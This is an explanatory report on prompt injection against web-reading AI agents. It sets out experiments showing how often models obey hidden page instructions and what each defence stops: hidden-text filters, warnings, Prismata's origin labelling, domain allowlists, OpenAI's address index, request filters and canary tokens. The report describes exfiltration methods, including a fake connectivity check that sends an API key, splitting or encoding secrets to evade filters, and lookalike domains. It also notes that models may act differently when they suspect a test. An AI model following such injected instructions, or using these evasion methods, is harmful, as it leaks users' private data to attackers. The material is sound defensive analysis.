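In 16% of all runs in Khodayari and colleagues' experiment, the model told the user that the page contained a suspicious instruction. The rate ranged from 4.8% for small models to 25.1% for the two closed ones. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it, for example by switching to German or by warning about the page while returning the output the injection specified.

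In about 70% of their runs, the closed models did not fail, obey the injection or mention it. A model that doesn't mention an injection has not necessarily been fooled. It may have recognised the injection and left it out of the summary, or treated it as an unimportant part of the page.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, as ChatGPT did with an early version of the George Washington page. If a model is more careful with an obvious test than with a convincing page, the test will underestimate obedience. The test could also overestimate obedience if a model recognises that it is in a sandbox and agrees to a payment because no real money is involved.

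Researchers can reduce the problem by using real pages, as Khodayari and colleagues and Zscaler did, and by separately counting the runs in which a model calls the page a test. Suppose a model does so in 30 of 100 runs and obeys in none of them, but obeys in seven of the other 70. It obeys in 7% of all runs, but in 10% of the runs where it does not mention a test. The 10% figure may be a better estimate for a more convincing page, although a model can also suspect a test without saying so.

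## Defences and what each one stops

An injected instruction does harm only if the fetch tool passes it to the model, the model acts on it, the agent's software allows the resulting tool call, and the request reaches a server the attacker can read. Developers can put a defence at any of these steps.

### Removing text that people cannot see

A fetch tool can discard hidden text before the model receives it. The simplest filters search the source code for known hiding methods, such as display:none, and miss text hidden another way. PDF files, for example, have a text mode that draws letters with neither outline nor fill, so the words are in the file but invisible on the page. *PhantomLint* therefore recommends detectors that do not depend on the hiding method.

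A more thorough filter renders the page and checks what a person would see. Khodayari and colleagues did this to classify the injections they had found. They loaded each page in Chrome, waited 30 seconds for its scripts to finish, and checked whether the text was tiny, faint, clipped or covered by another element. A fetch tool could run the same checks, but it would need to load every page in a full browser, and a 30-second wait would be impractical for an agent that reads many pages.

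Invisible Unicode characters need separate treatment from hidden page elements. The test software in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections in social media and similar content, has one setting that removes hidden and off-screen elements and another that standardises characters and removes zero-width ones. The second setting would damage Persian text, which needs some zero-width characters.

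Filters that strip hidden text would have removed Monperrus's one-pixel text, but they don't stop instructions in plain view. They also remove useful text, such as descriptions for blind visitors, answers in collapsed sections and Cloudflare's directive to read the Markdown version.

### Training and warning the model

Developers train models to ignore instructions in the content they read. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most known attacks on ChatGPT fail because training makes the model refuse. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker against its browser agent, so that it can find and fix remaining weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

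Attackers respond with more plausible wording. OpenAI describes a 2025 email that looked like a routine follow-up about staff changes and claimed that the assistant was authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked in 50% of tests with one specific user request. Some companies put a classifier in front of the agent to detect injections, but OpenAI writes that these classifiers usually miss such attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie and the classifier often lacks the context. OpenAI's article gives no overall success rates for the training or the classifiers.

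Operators who cannot retrain a model can add a warning to its system prompt or put tags around fetched text. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, February 2026) compared these measures with network restrictions. The researchers ran a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, on a local machine, with one server for hostile pages and another to record stolen data.

In every run, the user asked for a summary of a page. The agent's software automatically added a preview of the page to the model's input, including its title, description and body, without removing hidden text. The page contained an instruction, presented as a connectivity check, to put an API key into a URL and request that URL. The runs differed in where the instruction appeared (title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page through redirects, and whether the key had to be sent whole or in four pieces.

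The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), but in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer gave no sign of the theft, so a check on the answer alone would have missed it.

The researchers then tested each defence 30 times, with the instruction in the body of the page and the key sent whole.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent attempted a request | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
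|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking fetched text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and tags | 17 | 17 |
| List of allowed domains | 30 | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0 | 0 |

The warning prevented a third of the attacks. The tags had no effect on their own, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge the source of a text partly by its style. The warning and tags together prevented three more attacks than the warning alone, which could be due to chance.

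The setup made the attack easy because the key was already in the model's input and the standard system prompt covered little except how to call tools. Recent large models follow injected instructions far less often than this one did, so the comparison between defences is more useful than the absolute rates.

The warning told the model never to follow instructions from web content. Lan and colleagues did not measure how much this would hamper work with documentation.

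### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

Software can also restrict what an agent does after reading a hostile page. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes one such system from UC Berkeley. It protects agents that operate a browser on honest websites containing other people's text, such as a shop with customer reviews.

Prismata labels each part of a page by its origin, which can be the site's developer, a user, a hosted business such as a marketplace seller, or an outside source such as an advertiser. It uses language models to assign the labels, and an injection could mislead those models too. Prismata therefore limits what they can see:

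1. One model reads only the user's task and decides which kinds of content the task requires. Cancelling a subscription, for example, does not require customer reviews.
2. For each button, link or form field, a model sees the task and the chain of page elements that leads from the root of the DOM to that control. It decides whether the task requires the control. A review elsewhere on the page is not in this chain, so it cannot affect the decision.
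3. A model works down the same chain one level at a time and labels each element before seeing what is inside it. If it finds a heading such as "Reviews", everything below receives the label for user content. No element can be more trusted than the one that contains it.
4. Ordinary software applies the stricter of the permissions from steps 2 and 3. It removes content that the task does not require, makes other untrusted content read-only, and rejects any click the permissions do not allow.

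Suppose a user asks the agent to order a bow tie, and a review contains an instruction to reset the user's password. The model in step 2 does not receive the review as input. It classifies the account settings as unnecessary for the task, so the software disables the account settings button.

An injection can still mislead the labelling if it lies in the chain above a control and no heading or similar cue comes before it. To measure how often this arrangement occurs, Villa and Tan used language models to annotate 5,664 saved web pages. Of the 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, only 1,086 had a control beneath them, and 94 of those (about 0.1% of all the pieces) lacked a cue.

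The researchers consider 79 of the 94 low-risk because the controls are ordinary links. They argue that opening a link on a well-built site changes nothing, and they exclude links to other sites from the type of attack they study. But the address of a link can carry private data to another site, so 94 is the safer count when the concern is data theft.

Prismata was tested on WebArena, a set of realistic test websites, with an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini. The attacks used pop-ups designed to lure the agent to a malicious site by offering a shortcut, announcing that the task was complete or telling it to ignore its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the pop-up. Prismata reduced the average success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%, and all the remaining successes came from the shortcut pop-up. Under attack, the agent completed 23.0% of its tasks with Prismata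 and 4.5% without it.

When there was no attack, Prismata lowered the agent's task success from 29.9% to 26.6%, a drop of about one ninth. In a comparison on 20 tasks, the cost of model requests rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even though Prismata reused earlier labels. Their combined duration rose from about 1,650 to 4,130 seconds, but Prismata sends many requests at once, so the user's wait may have grown by less.

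The pop-up results may not apply to subtler attacks. In another test, an injection was meant to make the agent change the user's email address through the site's own account settings. Without Prismata, the attack worked in one of 21 attempts under one version of the user's task and in none under the other, so Prismata's perfect score there is weak evidence that it stops such attacks.

Prismata also treats whatever the site's developer wrote as trusted. The attackers in PromptArmor's Antigravity demonstration and on Zscaler's fake documentation site wrote their own pages, so Prismata would have treated their instructions as trusted. It also would not reliably stop a callback address planted by a site's owner.

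Lan and colleagues propose a broader method called taint tracking, which they did not test. The agent's software would mark all text from a fetched page as untrusted and carry that mark over to any tool call the text influenced. It could then block the call or ask the user before sending anything out. Nearly every useful command in documentation work comes from a fetched page, so this rule might make a coding agent interrupt its user constantly.

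### Restricting addresses

In the *Silent Egress* comparison, a list of allowed domains stopped every attack, even though the agent attempted a request in all 30 runs. The list works even if an attack has fooled the model, because ordinary software checks the address after the model has chosen it. However, the list also stops the agent from reading useful pages on unlisted sites.

Small errors in how an agent checks addresses can defeat a list of trusted domains. According to Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052*, versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 checked only whether an address began with a trusted name. An attacker could register a longer domain that started with the same characters, and the agent could request it without asking the user. Anthropic also warns that a Cyrillic letter can make a hostile domain look identical to a trusted one.

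An exact match to a listed domain is not enough if strangers can collect data there, as they could with Google Forms in the Superhuman case. A trusted site may also redirect the agent to an untrusted one. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that strict lists produce frequent warnings, and people can get used to clicking through them without reading.

OpenAI instead checks the exact address against its index of public addresses, collected by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, ChatGPT can open it automatically. Otherwise, ChatGPT has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

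This stops most addresses that the agent composes from private data. If an injection makes the agent add a user's email address to a link, the crawler has almost certainly never encountered the resulting address. An address that was public before the conversation began is unlikely to contain the user's data.

For the same reason, the rule does not stop a fixed callback. The page's author can publish one address for all visitors and wait for the crawler to find it. An agent's later request reveals that something read the page, but the address contains nothing about the user. The rule does stop a callback with a new token for each visit, because the crawler has never seen that version of the address.

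An attacker can also publish many addresses and learn something from which ones the agent opens, much as Paul did with his alphabetical links. OpenAI acknowledges this remaining leak, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The security blog calls the rule a significant improvement and suggests stopping the agent from requesting the same address twice in a session, to make longer messages harder to send. It also warns that every OpenAI product has to use the check. The company's macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier version of it.

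The rule slows some ordinary browsing. Websites can ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and OpenAI then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. New pages that the crawler has not yet found also fail the automatic check.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional, stricter mode for people who handle especially sensitive information. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. Even a fixed callback therefore records nothing when ChatGPT reads the page, although the crawler that made the copy may have triggered it earlier. OpenAI introduced the mode for organisations in February and began offering it to personal accounts in June.

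The table compares how these rules treat three kinds of address planted or requested by a hostile page.

| Rule | Address composed from private data | Fixed public callback | Callback with a new token for each visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed domains | Blocked unless the domain is listed | Blocked unless the domain is listed | Blocked unless the domain is listed |
| Claude's consumer app before the July 2026 fix | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
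| Claude's consumer app after the fix | Blocked | Blocked unless the user or a search supplies it | Blocked |
| OpenAI's public index | Blocked or shown to the user | Allowed once the crawler has found it | Blocked or shown to the user |
| Stored pages only | No live request | No live request | No live request |

Lockdown Mode also has the biggest drawbacks. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting switches off deep research and agent mode, and search results may be out of date or missing. An injection in a stored page can still distort the answer. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, so developers who use that coding agent have to restrict its access separately.

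### Checking outgoing requests

An agent's software can also inspect each request and block any that appear to contain secrets. This allows the agent to visit unfamiliar sites, but the software has to detect the secrets for this to work, and a filter that looks for passwords will not block a request containing the name of the user's employer.

The keyword filter in *Silent Egress* shows how hard such checks are to evaluate. No requests reached the attacker while the filter was active, but it blocked requests in only seven of the 30 runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the key. A key changed in this way should have passed the filter, so their suggestion does not explain why the other 23 runs leaked nothing.

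The filter for random-looking values has a similar problem. It blocks values longer than ten characters if their Shannon entropy, a measure that rises with the variety of characters, is above 4 bits per character. The researchers' example key has 20 characters and an entropy of about 3.85 bits per character, so it would have passed. The researchers suggest that the model avoided such values when the filter was active, but the filter they describe sent the model no signal that it was active. The perfect scores are therefore poor evidence that either filter works.

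The filter for suspicious addresses blocks those containing words such as "steal", "leak" and "collect". The attacker's address in the paper's examples contains "collect", but a real attacker would choose a different word.

Splitting a secret across several requests makes it harder to detect. In part of the experiment, the injected instruction told the agent to send the key in four pieces. Leak@1, the share of all runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data, fell from 96.7% when the agent sent the key whole to 26.3% when it sent the key in pieces.

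Part of the 73% drop came from failed attacks, since the longer instructions were harder for the model to carry out. The agent contacted the attacker in about 99% of runs when told to send the whole key and 77% when told to send it in pieces. Among the runs in which it made contact, the share with recognisable data in the first request fell by about 65%. The 73% figure does not measure how much less data the attacker received.

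The measurements also contain an error. Leak@3 covers the first three requests, so it cannot be lower than Leak@1, but the paper reports a lower Leak@3 of 15.8% for split keys. The results support the general point that a filter may miss a secret when it examines each request separately, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a detector for secrets leaked in pieces over a conversation. It estimates how much of a secret each output reveals and adds up the estimates. When the total reaches 90% of a set limit, the detector removes the most suspicious parts of the output, and at 100% it blocks the output. Lowering the limit reduces how much can leak but interrupts more legitimate work.

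After an attack, logs help an operator work out what data was sent out, provided that they include requests made by every tool and by the user's browser. But logs only record leaks, and to prevent one, the software has to hold the request until it has finished checking it. OpenAI uses its address check this way and either blocks a suspicious transmission or shows the user the information and asks for approval. Asking for approval takes the user's time, and people can approve a harmful request if its stated purpose sounds reasonable.

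### Protecting system prompts

An operator can limit the damage from a leaked system prompt by leaving passwords and keys out of it. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises against treating the prompt as a secret or a security control. One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. The bank's own software should enforce that limit.

The operator can also detect leaks by planting a marker, often called a canary, in the system prompt. *Canary Tokens for LLMs* explains that the marker is a random string with no other purpose, accompanied by an instruction never to reveal it. Software searches every reply and tool call for the string before releasing them. If the marker appears in the address of a request, an injection is probably sending the prompt to someone else, and the software can block the request and end the session.

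Models produce text in small pieces, so the search has to catch a marker that is split between them. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes a detector that does this by joining each new section of output to the previous one. It still looks for the exact sequence. The table shows how this works for an invented marker, "heron-4182".

| What the agent sends | Does an exact search find the marker? |
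|---|---|
| The prompt with heron-4182 | Yes |
| The marker in reverse, 2814-noreh | No |
| The marker in Base64, a common encoding: aGVyb24tNDE4Mg== | No |
| A paraphrase or translation that leaves out the marker | No |
| "heron" in one request and "4182" in the next | No, if the software checks each request separately |

Software can decode common formats before searching for a secret, but an attacker can use a format it doesn't decode. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* tests ten ways of disguising a secret, including look-alike letters, partial copies and slow leaks over many turns.

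The marker can fail even when the attacker does not try to avoid it. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested the default marker checks in two security tools, Vigil and Rebuff, and found that they missed every prompt leak. Both tools put the marker in front of the system prompt, and the models repeated their instructions without it. The researchers suspect that the models did not treat the marker as part of those instructions. Software can catch such copies by searching for passages of the system prompt itself, but this fails if the agent encodes or rewords the text.

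A marker takes little work to add and rarely interferes with normal work, because a long random string is unlikely to appear by chance. But it detects only leaks of the text around it. If an agent follows an injection and sends only the user's home directory or latest email, the marker stays in the system prompt and the software raises no alarm.
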